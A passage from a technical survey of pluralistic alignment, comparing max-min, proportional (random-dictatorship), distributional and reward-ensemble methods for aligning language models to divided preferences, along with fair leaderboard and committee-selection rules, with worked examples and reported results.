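*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies such choices for public decisions, such as how a broadcaster should divide its airtime. Under one of its requirements, unanimous fair share, if 10% of people have identical preferences, they should like the outcome at least 10% of the time. Proportional shares satisfy this requirement here, but maximizing the average does not. Max-min also violates it, because the majority is entitled to 90% and gets 50%, while the minority gets more than its 10% share.

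In their words, "numbers do not matter to the egalitarian rule", which treats any number of people with identical preferences as one person. The lottery would still be 50–50 if the minority were 1% of the population or a single individual. If another individual preferred a different response from those two, each of the three would be chosen with probability 1/3. Someone whose preferences exactly match another person's could abstain without changing the result.

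### When people belong to several groups

The clusters in MaxMin-RLHF do not overlap, but developers could apply the same rule to overlapping groups such as women, young people and rural residents, since it requires only an average utility for each group. A person in two groups counts in both averages. Her influence is the sum, over her groups, of each group's weight divided by its size. Suppose women and young people are tied for the lowest average utility, and each group has 500 members and a weight of one-half. A young woman then has twice the influence of an older woman or a young man, and an older man has none.

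Broad groups can also hide the people the rule is meant to protect. In the earlier example of four equal intersections, only young women wanted B. Women and young people each averaged 0.5 under any policy, so a policy that always served A would be a solution to max-min over women, men, young people and older people. Adding young women as a separate group changes the solution to 50–50.

That seems reasonable for a quarter of the population, but a tiny group would have the same effect. With two responses and these utilities, a 50–50 lottery gives every group 0.5, and any move toward A makes groups that lean toward B worse off. As long as a group leans each way, the solution is 50–50, however small the groups are and however slightly they lean.

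With many small intersections, chance alone will produce such a group. Suppose there are 480 intersections with three annotators each, and 90% of the people in every intersection prefer A. In about 13 of the intersections, two or three of the annotators will prefer B. If developers treat these annotators' answers as their groups' opinions, max-min will serve B half the time, although no group actually favors it. Learning features from everyone's data, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, would reduce such errors by relying more on other people's judgments.

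### The egalitarian defense

Ignoring group sizes makes more sense when people differ in their needs rather than their opinions. Aziz and colleagues give the example of a club that must offer important training to all its members. Similarly, a language model might be able to answer a medical question in technical or plain language. Suppose 99% of users value the technical answer at 1 and the plain one at 0.9, while 1% cannot understand the technical answer and value it at 0 and the plain one at 0.9. Maximizing the average means always giving the technical answer, and proportional shares give it 99% of the time. Max-min always gives the plain answer, which is slightly worse for most users but much better for the rest.

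A second argument is that a group's share of the training data often reflects whom the developers recruited. A rule that ignores shares does not reproduce that imbalance, although it still needs enough data to learn what each group wants.

Neither argument shows that an opinion held by one person in a thousand deserves half of a model's answers. Aziz and colleagues themselves think group size should matter in public budgeting and broadcasting.

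Developers can protect needs without adopting max-min in full by guaranteeing each group a minimum utility, then maximizing the average. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Latham and Moharrami (2026). Ding and colleagues use the same idea in a proof about labeling budgets. They first buy the fewest answers that bring each group up to its minimum, then spend the rest of the budget where an answer removes the most error. In the 90–10 example, a minimum of 0.1 for both groups gives the proportional lottery, and a minimum of 0.5 gives the max-min lottery. No lottery can guarantee both groups more than 0.5, so developers who name many groups may be unable to meet every minimum.

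## Population-proportional alignment: giving each view its share of the answers

Max-min training can give a single dissenter as large a share of a model's answers as everyone else combined, while training for average welfare can give a large minority no share. A proportional policy would give each view a share of the answers that matches its support.

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar near-tie to show that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, standard reward learning and Nash learning both produce a model that always gives A. If 2% of annotators switched from A to B, both methods would produce a model that always gives B.

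This happens even if the reward model records the 51–49 split perfectly, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, because the policy step looks only for the highest score. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for drifting, which pulls the shares toward those of the starting model, with a bonus for variety, so that training maximizes

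average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x).

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which restores the 51–49 split regardless of which response the starting model favored. For Llama-2-7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's predicted shares was 29% lower than with standard training. For OPT-1.3B, it was 41% lower.

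With three or more responses, the bonus gives proportional shares only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the population correctly. In the earlier car-free streets example, the resulting policy would give exemptions 51% and broad expansion 38%, although 60% of annotators ranked broad expansion first. The present rules, which nobody ranked first, would get 11%.

### A measure of proportionality

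Kim and colleagues group annotators by their favorite response. Write w_k for the share of annotators who rank response y_k first. A method satisfies population-proportional alignment at level α if

π(y_k) / w_k ≥ α

for every response that anyone ranks first. At α = 0.5, a view that 30% of annotators hold gets at least 15% of the answers. At α = 1, every share matches exactly, because the probabilities and the population shares both add up to one. In the near-tie, standard learning and Nash learning both have an α of 0, since B gets nothing.

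A second requirement limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. However the group lies, the probability of its favorite must not exceed γ₁ · w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group that makes up 20% of the population can therefore get at most 20% of the answers if γ₁ is 1, and at most 60% if γ₁ is 0.5. A group may still gain from lying, but it cannot make the policy always choose its favorite.

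### Drawing one person at random

Random dictatorship fully meets both requirements. For each prompt, the rule picks one person at random and returns that person's favorite response, so a response that 49% of people like best appears 49% of the time.

The rule also protects every group that anyone could name. Take any set S of people from a population of n, and let F be the set of responses that are the favorite of at least one member of S. Then

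probability that the answer is in F ≥ |S| / n.

This holds because the person drawn belongs to S with probability |S|/n, and whenever she does, the answer is her favorite, which is in F.

The proof also works for overlapping groups, so the guarantee covers women, young people, rural residents and all their intersections at once. Suppose young women are 20% of the population and all like C best, young men are 30% and all like A best, older women are 30% and all like B best, and older men are 20% and all like A best. The lottery then picks A with probability 50%, B with probability 30% and C with probability 20%.

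| | Share of population | Members' favorites | Chance that the answer is one of these | Chance that an average member gets her own favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | B, C | 50% | 26% |
| Men | 50% | A | 50% | 50% |
| Young people | 50% | A, C | 70% | 38% |
| Older people | 50% | A, B | 80% | 38% |
| Young women | 20% | C | 20% | 20% |

The first four groups are each entitled to 50%, which makes 200% in total. They can all receive it because one answer can be a favorite in several groups. The rule draws people, not groups, so nobody counts twice.

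The last column shows how much weaker the guarantee is for a divided group. Half of the answers are some woman's favorite, but because women disagree, the average woman gets her favorite only 26% of the time. In general, the average member's rate is at least the group's population share times the sum of the squared shares of opinion within the group, here 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26. If all members agree, that sum is 1 and the group gets its full share.

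*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses the same guarantee for public budgets and calls it group fair share. For every set S of the n voters, the projects that at least one member of S approves must together receive at least |S|/n of the money. If each voter approves exactly one project, only random dictatorship's shares satisfy this. Each project must get at least the fraction of the money that matches its fraction of the voters, and because these fractions add up to one, no project can get more.

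Approximate proportionality protects overlapping groups too. The responses in F are the favorites of at least |S|/n of the population, so a policy at level α gives them at least α · |S|/n of the probability.

If the annotators do not match the population, developers can draw them with unequal chances, and a group's total weight then replaces |S|/n in the guarantee. Developers have to fix the weights before they see anyone's preferences, or people might gain by lying. Plain random dictatorship prevents this because a person's report matters only when the rule draws her, and telling the truth then gets her what she likes best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites Allan Gibbard's 1977 result that no other kind of rule is as resistant to lying if people may have any preferences.

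Developers need not store a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give each person the same average welfare as random dictatorship would, or arbitrarily close to it. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model chooses between two responses. The match holds only on average over prompts, so the shares on any one prompt may be wrong. In the same setting, pooling everyone's comparisons has the same average effect as letting a random annotator decide each prompt, if the model chooses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities.

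Random dictatorship does not account for how much people care. Suppose that 90% of people prefer A by 1 point and 10% prefer B by 10 points. B is better on average, by 0.1 points, but random dictatorship picks A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases the welfare loss can be arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable. They found only limited losses with real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have done better with a coin toss between the two responses than with random dictatorship. The same was true of pooled training, and even of the policy with the highest average welfare.

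### Three obstacles

Random dictatorship requires knowing each person's favorite response, which can't be determined from anonymous pairwise votes. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations ranking three responses. In the first, one-third of people rank them ABC, one-third BAC and one-third CAB. In the second, two-thirds rank them ABC and one-third CBA. In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C and two-thirds prefer B to C. But the proportional shares are one-third each in the first population, while in the second they are two-thirds for A, nothing for B and one-third for C.

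Here too, developers could tell the populations apart by linking two comparisons from the same person, since only a third of the first population prefers A to both rivals, compared with two-thirds of the second. They could also ask people to pick the best of three. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, these best-of-three questions reveal essentially everything about a population's preferences. But a language model can phrase an answer in many ways, so developers would still have to decide which answers express the same view.

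The second obstacle is a limit on α for any method that uses only the pairwise vote shares. Suppose the vote on every pair of M responses splits 50–50. Any such method must give at least one response a probability of 1/M or less. The votes are consistent with a population in which half of the people rank that response first and the other half rank it last. Its population share would then be 1/2, so its ratio would be at most 2/M. Therefore, no such method can guarantee an α above 0.2 with ten responses, or above 0.1 with twenty.

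The third obstacle remains even if developers know everyone's complete ranking. No rule can both guarantee some positive α and always serve a Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. A is the Condorcet winner, so it must get all the probability. B gets none, so its ratio is 0/0.4 = 0 even though 40% of people like it best. Without a drift penalty, Nash learning chooses a maximal lottery, so it always serves a Condorcet winner when there is one and therefore cannot be proportional.

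### Estimating shares from each response's worst result

Pairwise votes do at least limit how large each group can be. Let u_i be the worst result of response y_i, meaning the lowest share of votes it gets against any rival. Everyone who ranks y_i first prefers it to every rival, so it gets at least w_i of the vote in each comparison, and w_i cannot exceed u_i. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* makes probabilities proportional to these upper bounds:

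π(y_i) = u_i / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M).

Since w_i ≤ u_i, the ratio π(y_i)/w_i is at least 1 divided by the sum of the bounds. Developers can calculate that sum from the votes, so they know how proportional the policy is guaranteed to be. With two responses, the bounds are the exact population shares and α is 1. With more, any two bounds add up to at most 1, because the two responses' vote shares against each other add up to 1. Adding this up over all pairs of the M responses gives a total of at most M/2 for the bounds. The rule therefore achieves an α of at least 2/M, which is the most that any method can guarantee from these votes.

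A setting s, which Kim and colleagues call β, moves the policy toward majority rule by making each response's probability proportional to u_i · exp(s · u_i). As s grows, the response whose worst head-to-head result is highest gets nearly all the probability. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, is that response, because it wins more than 50% against every other response, and each of the others gets less than 50% against it.

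In a proof, Kim and colleagues use a population of 100 annotators who rank three responses. Thirty rank them ABC, 30 ACB, 30 BCA and 10 CAB.

| | Ranked first by | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Worst result (u) | Proportional rule | With s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – | 70% | 60% | 0.6 | 46% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 30% | – | 60% | 0.3 | 23% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 40% | – | 0.4 | 31% | 8% |

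The bounds add up to 1.3, so α is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. A and B get 77% of their fair shares, while C gets three times its fair share. C does well because many annotators rank it second, and the votes could look the same if C were the first choice of a large group. For example, they could come from a population in which 40% rank C first and 30% rank each of the others first. The rule allows for both possibilities. With s = 10, α falls to about 0.07, and standard learning and Nash learning would both always serve A.

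The example also shows how much a group can gain by lying. If B's supporters falsely ranked C last, C's worst result would drop to 0.1 and A's would rise to 0.7, raising B's probability from 23% to 27%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group cannot push its favorite above u/(u + 1 − w), which is 30% here. This limit never exceeds (w + 1)/2, whatever the other votes.

Careless choices are a bigger problem for this rule than for random dictatorship with known favorites. Suppose everyone agrees on the best of ten responses, but annotators pick the other response in 5% of the comparisons that include it. The best response's worst result is then 0.95, and the other nine can each have a worst result as high as 0.05. At that maximum, the rule would serve a response that is nobody's favorite 32% of the time, or 50% of the time if there were twenty responses. The theorems don't cover this case because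 they assume that every annotator has a strict ranking and reports it without error.

### Movies, colors and writing styles

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 trials. The win rate is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the policy's movie to one picked at random. Standard learning had a win rate of 0.778 and Nash learning 0.771, both with an α of 0. The proportional rule had a win rate of 0.599 and an α of 0.487.

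An α of 0.487 is far above the 0.1 that the rule guarantees for any set of 20 movies. But the policy's choices were only somewhat more popular than random ones. Raising s increased the win rate to that of standard learning but reduced α to 0. Lying raised a group's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard learning, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method with s = 1.

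The second set of experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to pick the alternative most likely to beat each response, which gave an estimate of that response's worst result. In the second, it learned to answer with the corresponding probabilities. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

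One task asked about favorite colors, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The others used about 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. As in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the groups disagreed about the level of expertise (elementary school or PhD) in one task and about style (friendly or unfriendly) in the other. Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, followed by α:

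| | Proportional rule | With s = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.616 / 0.088 | 0.843 / 0.0003 | 0.857 / 0.0000 |
| Level of expertise | 0.761 / 0.143 | 0.764 / 0.127 | 0.770 / 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 / 0.501 | 0.853 / 0.364 | 0.848 / 0.379 |

The proportional rule has the highest α in each row, but all these figures are well below what the theory guarantees, so the trained model did not carry out the rule it was supposed to learn. On the color questions, the exact rule guarantees an α of at least 0.2. Naming a color at random would score at least 0.1, because each color would get a tenth of the answers and at most 100% of people can favor it. With two groups, the exact rule gives an α of 1. If the shortfall fell on the smaller group, that group got about 3% of the answers in the expertise task and 10% in the style task, instead of 20%.

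Measurement may be part of the problem. For colors, Kim and colleagues could read each answer's probability directly from the model. For the other tasks, they made GPT-4.1 give each answer one of two labels, so an answer at an ordinary adult level still counted as "elementary" or "PhD". They blame noise from this labeling for the weak effect of s. They consider measuring proportionality accurately in language models an open problem and describe their results as initial evidence.

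### Choosing an opinion before writing the answer

If developers already know how opinion is divided, they do not have to infer it from pairwise votes. Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, developed, starts from survey results. The model first produces a marker for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and then writes an answer that expresses it. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is therefore

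sum over opinions b of (probability of b given x) × (probability of y given b and x).

Training adjusts the two factors separately. One part of the loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the opinion markers are from the survey's. The other part is the DPO loss, with each comparison paired with an opinion and the answer that expresses that opinion treated as the winner. An annotator who prefers a critical answer and one who prefers a favorable answer then train the model's responses to different opinions, instead of pulling it in opposite directions on the same prompt.

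Yao and colleagues used surveys from three countries on global issues, with conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote to express each survey answer. They measured the error in the shares of opinions by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models they trained:

| | Error after ordinary fine-tuning | Error after DPO | Error after the new method | Answers that express the chosen opinion (new method) |
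|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 59% |

The shares were much less accurate after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and more accurate after the new method. The new method also had the smallest error on movie reviews, where the model chose a rating from 1 to 5 before writing. But the last column shows a serious limitation. According to GPT-4o, only 57% to 59% of the answers contained the opinion the model had just chosen. Users read the answers, so accurate shares of markers do not ensure accurate shares of views. DPO did worse on this measure too, with 39% to 47%.

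Yao and colleagues also give an example about the European Union's response to climate change, which 56% of survey respondents called a "somewhat good job" and 8% a "very bad job". Their model's sample answer expressed the 8% view, which they present as a sign of fair representation. A single answer is weak evidence of this, since a proportional model would give that view only about one time in twelve.

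The method needs data in which people state their opinions, and Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each country. Within a country, though, overlapping groups need no special treatment. If the survey represents the population and every answer expresses the chosen opinion, drawing an opinion in proportion to its support is random dictatorship over the survey's options. The guarantee of random dictatorship then covers women, young people and young women.

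### When a random answer is acceptable

The groups in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cannot overlap, because each annotator has one favorite response, and they change from prompt to prompt. Proportional shares for favorites still imply the guarantee for overlapping groups. But that guarantee covers the model's total output, not what a group's own members receive. In the example with age and gender, other people receive 80% of the answers that give young women's favorite, and only a group-conditioned policy could change that.

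Ignoring everything below the first choice can also make everyone worse off. In the earlier 70–30 prompt, both sides would prefer the compromise answer to the lottery that random dictatorship gives them, but random dictatorship never chooses it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts only top choices and leave lower preferences to future work.

Aziz and colleagues describe a variant, the conditional utilitarian rule, that helps if people report every response they find acceptable. Each person still controls 1/n of the probability but gives it to whichever of their acceptable responses has the most support from others. The compromise gets all the probability if both sides accept it. According to Tang and colleagues, this rule also satisfies group fair share, so every overlapping group keeps its guarantee, and it is as resistant to lying as random dictatorship. The conditional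 utilitarian rule can still miss outcomes that would be better for everyone. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can always avoid this while also resisting lies and giving each person at least 1/n of the outcome.

Whether people should accept a random answer depends on the question. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, Aziz (2020) notes that drawing lots, sharing time and alternating over repeated decisions are mathematically equivalent ways of treating two opposed people fairly. Someone who asks a model for a joke every day experiences something like alternation and may welcome the variety. Someone who asks once whether to accept a job offer gets one view and may not know that there were others. Aziz and colleagues make a similar distinction. For frequent decisions with low stakes, fairness calls for a mixture. For rare decisions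 with high stakes, a single outcome is normally best and a lottery is second best.

Any kind of proportional sharing works poorly for questions of fact. If 10% of annotators falsely believe that a vaccine causes a disease, one user in ten gets that false answer from a proportional model. The problem is worse for safety, because a user can keep asking. If 5% of annotators prefer an answer with dangerous instructions, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Developers would have to exclude such answers before applying proportional sharing.

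On disputed, high-stakes questions, developers could avoid the lottery by having the model give an Overton-pluralistic or steerable answer or, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, a statement that people on different sides can accept. Halpern and colleagues also mention sampling from a mixture of reward models, which they consider especially useful in creative work, where it keeps a model from repeating the same few high-scoring answers.

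## Reward ensembles and leaderboards: using several models instead of one

Developers can keep several reward models, each with its own consistent preferences, and decide later how to combine them, instead of fitting every view into one set of answer probabilities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure whether such a reward ensemble matches a population. The method requires no information about who the annotators are.

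### Matching vote shares

An ensemble consists of reward models r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to one. For any two responses, let p̂(y ≻ y′) be the total weight of the models that score y higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if p̂(y ≻ y′) equals P(y ≻ y′), the share of annotators who prefer y. Its calibration error is

average of (p̂(y ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′))²,

taken over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model.

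Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B. A single reward model scores one response higher, so p̂, its estimate of the share who prefer A, is either 1 or 0. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 if the model scores A higher and 0.7² = 0.49 if it scores B higher. Combining a model that scores A higher, with a weight of 0.7, and one that scores B higher, with a weight of 0.3, gives p̂ = 0.7 and no error.

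This comparison treats a single reward model as deterministic, although Bradley–Terry scores also predict vote shares. A lead of 0.85 predicts a 70% vote, so one model can match a single pair exactly. It usually cannot match several pairs at once. In the car-free streets example, 60% of annotators ranked broad expansion first and the other 40% ranked it last:

| | Broad expansion over exemptions | Broad expansion over present rules | Exemptions over present rules | Calibration error |
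|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 60% | 100% | – |
| Best deterministic reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.107 |
| Bradley–Terry predictions | 42% | 78% | 82% | 0.031 |
| Two rewards, weighted 60–40 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0 |

### How many models are enough

One reward model per annotator would give perfect calibration, but developers never see anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. The problem is hard even though the ensemble never needs more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models for m responses, or 46 models for ten responses.

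Approximate calibration takes fewer models. For any ε > 0, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, has an average squared error of at most ε. To prove this, suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight each one's reward function by 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k annotators does as well as the average set. So 25 models are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for a typical miss of 5 points. These numbers don't depend on how many annotators, prompts or responses there are.

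The smaller the minority, the larger an ensemble must be to outperform a single deterministic reward. When annotators split 70–30 on a pair, an ensemble of three randomly drawn annotators has a lower expected error (0.07) than the best deterministic reward (0.09). When they split 95–5, the ensemble needs 20 annotators to do better than a reward that ignores the minority, because that reward's expected error is only 0.0025.

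The same problem affects a method for removing extreme models. Halpern and colleagues score each reward model by how often it disagrees with a random annotator, and call it an outlier if its score is far above the lowest achievable. They prove that outliers have limited weight in a well-calibrated ensemble, so developers can remove them without losing much calibration. But suppose 95% of annotators agree on everything and 5% always hold the opposite view. The majority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 5% of the time, and the minority's 95% of the time. If developers set the limit at 11 times the lowest score, or 55%, the procedure removes the minority's model.

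A further theorem bounds the gap between the error measured on a sample and the error on the whole population, apart from a constant that comes from having few annotators per pair. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models and to the complexity of each, which is another reason to keep ensembles small. The bound is far too pessimistic to be a practical guide to sample size. For eight reward models, each a weighted sum of 4,096 features, it requires about 12 billion comparisons to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

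### Adding one model at a time

Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first model to match the vote shares, not the majority's choices, so they need several judgments per pair. Then they calculate the difference between the ensemble's share and the annotators' share on each pair, train the next model on those differences, and recalculate all the weights. For example, if annotators split 70–30 on a pair and the first model prefers the majority's response, the ensemble gives that response a share of 100%, which is 30 points too high. Training pushes the next model toward the minority's response, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then remove the error.

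They trained eight reward models, each starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets:

| | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority | Error of any deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | at least 0.137 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | at least 0.068 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | at least 0.058 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | at least 0.026 |

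(The last column is the square of the average minority share. The true limit is higher when some pairs are more divided than others.)

On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the limit for a deterministic reward on every dataset, and the gains leveled off at around six. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another. This is good evidence that a few models can capture much of the disagreement, but beating the limit does not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single Bradley–Terry model. The judgments in PersonalLLM also came from other reward models, not from people.

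Developers may not need several models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a single model that produces a range of possible scores for each response. Its scores fell into separate clusters more often on examples where human ratings were more divided.

### What vote shares leave out

The method needs no group labels because the vote shares are its only target. Developers do not have to decide which groups count or divide their data among hundreds of intersections. But matching the overall shares does not ensure that any particular intersection is represented. Suppose that four intersections are equally large and answer two prompts as follows:

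| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Young women and older men prefer | A | B |
| Young men and older women prefer | B | A |
| Reward model 1 (weight 0.5) scores higher | A | A |
| Reward model 2 (weight 0.5) scores higher | B | B |

Both votes split 50–50, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But neither model agrees with anyone on both prompts, so a young woman would get the wrong answer to one of them whichever model she chose. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same vote shares, so they aim for any ensemble that matches the shares rather than the one that matches the actual people.

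Calibration on pairs does not ensure that an ensemble correctly represents how many people favor each option either. In Kim and colleagues' example of two populations with identical pairwise votes, B is the favorite of a third of the first population but of no one in the second. An ensemble that copied the second population would be perfectly calibrated to the first on pairs, but none of its models would rank B first.

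After training a policy for each reward model, developers could show users all the policies' answers, merge the answers into one statement or let users choose a policy. They could also draw one policy per query, with probabilities equal to the weights. Users would then see answers from

π(y | x) = α₁ · π₁(y | x) + … + α_k · π_k(y | x),

which is a single randomized policy, and one model could in principle learn to produce it. If every member always gave its favorite response, this would be random dictatorship with reward models in place of people.

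The result also depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, each reward model scores its own side's response 1 point higher, and the starting model is equally likely to give either response. With β = 1, each policy gives its side's response only 73% of the time, so the majority's response appears 59% of the time overall. With β = 0.1, it appears 70% of the time. A weak penalty nearly eliminates the minority's response when there is only one reward model, but it brings an ensemble's shares closer to the weights.

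Averaging the members' outputs can still favor the majority's view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested a hate-speech classifier that predicted each annotator's label separately and then averaged the predictions. On posts where annotators disagreed, about 70% of its final labels matched the majority's, a share similar to that of a classifier trained on majority votes.

### A shortlist that leaves no large coalition out

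People also often use leaderboards to choose among finished models. On the website LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these choices. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a ranking doesn't reveal whether the top models suit all users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in reverse. The leaderboard's top three are a, b and c, the three that the 40% like least. The same pairwise votes could come from a population in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c, for whom the top three would be an excellent shortlist.

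The proposed remedy is local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything in the set. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the shortlist of a, b and c is not locally stable, while a, b and f would be. A shortlist of only a and b would also be locally stable, because the limit for two models is half of the users.

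A locally stable set does not always exist. Suppose half of the users prefer models a, b, c and d to all others, and are evenly split between the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. The other half have the same pattern of preferences for e, f, g and h. If the set has three places, one half gets at most one of its four models, say a. But three-quarters of that half, or 37.5% of all users, prefer d to a, which is enough to make the set unstable.

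Haghtalab and colleagues therefore aim for approximate stability, where the share of users who prefer an outside model is at most γ/k. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. It finds a lottery over small sets of models that is approximately stable for the users who are not yet satisfied.
2. It picks one set from that lottery and adds it to the shortlist. A user counts as satisfied if her favorite in the chosen set is at least as good as her favorite in a randomly drawn set at least a quarter of the time.
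3. It repeats this for the remaining users, with about half as many places in each round.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its users unsatisfied. In the first round, at most 8/k of all users can prefer the same outside model to the chosen set. In the second round, the set is half as large but there are about a quarter as many users, so the limit falls to 4/k, and it keeps halving in later rounds. The limits add up to 16/k, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The number of comparisons each user makes is roughly proportional to k.

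With 16 places or fewer, this guarantee has no force, since 16/k is at least 100%. With 64 places, it ensures that no more than about a quarter of users prefer any given outside model to the whole shortlist. To produce a full ranking, a second algorithm joins shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, which makes the guarantee four times weaker.

The algorithms did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose rankings varied around 20 central rankings, one for each of the largest categories of prompts on LMArena. When users stayed close to the central rankings, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five of 20 models both violated local stability. With more variation, only the top five did, and with the most variation, neither did. Both new ranking methods satisfied local stability at every length. The simulated users differed by type of task, not by age, gender or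 region, so the results don't show which kinds of people the current leaderboard underserves. The algorithms also choose which models each user compares next, so developers can't apply them directly to data they have already collected.

### One representative or a fair share

Local stability resembles justified representation, which protects any n/k voters who all approve the same candidate. Both cover every sufficiently large coalition, whether or not it has been named, and both can require as little as one representative for it. Because one representative can be enough, Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, do not regard justified representation as a requirement of proportionality. Justified representation is also easy to satisfy by repeatedly adding the candidate approved by the largest number of voters who do not yet have a representative they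 approve, according to *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026).

The guarantee covers at least one member of a coalition, but not all of them, because coalitions can overlap. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 12 voters fill three seats from candidates a, b, c and d. For each candidate, two voters approve only that candidate. The other four voters each approve a different one of the pairs ab, bc, cd and da. Each candidate therefore has four supporters, enough to deserve a seat, but representing every supporter would take four seats.

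Stronger requirements guarantee more representation to larger coalitions. Under extended justified representation, if ℓ · n/k voters agree on at least ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters must approve ℓ members of the committee. Proportionality for solid coalitions is a similar requirement for rankings. If more than ℓ/(k + 1) of the voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, in any order, the committee must include at least ℓ of that set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ candidates. Suppose the committee has nine places and 40% of users rank the same four models on top, with the same favorite. Local stability requires the committee to include only that favorite, while proportionality for solid coalitions requires three of the four.

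Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no method can reliably check this stronger requirement for a committee of k models, even if it knows how the population ranks every set of k models. With two places, the data are pairwise votes. Consider two populations, each with four equally common rankings:

| | Rankings | A ranked first | B ranked first | C ranked first | Every pairwise vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
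| Population 1 | ABC, CBA, ACB, BCA | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50–50 |
| Population 2 | BAC, CAB, BCA, ACB | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50–50 |

Any model that is the favorite of more than a third of users must be on the two-model shortlist. A shortlist of B and C therefore fails in population 1 but passes in population 2, even though the votes are identical. The general proof uses k + 1 such populations, each with a different model that must be included. A shortlist of k models leaves one out, and the votes can't be used to tell whether that model is the required one. Choosing at random helps little, since no randomized method can guarantee a correct shortlist with a probability above k/(k + 1). In this example, asking people for their favorite of all three models would show which models must be included.

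Approval ballots allow much stronger guarantees. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, settled the central open question in this field by proving that some committee is always in the core. This means that no coalition can use its share of the seats, one for every n/k members, to choose candidates that give every member more representatives she approves. The result includes an efficient algorithm and a computer-checked proof, and it implies extended justified representation. (The core for citizens' assemblies, which compares distances between people, can only be approximated.)

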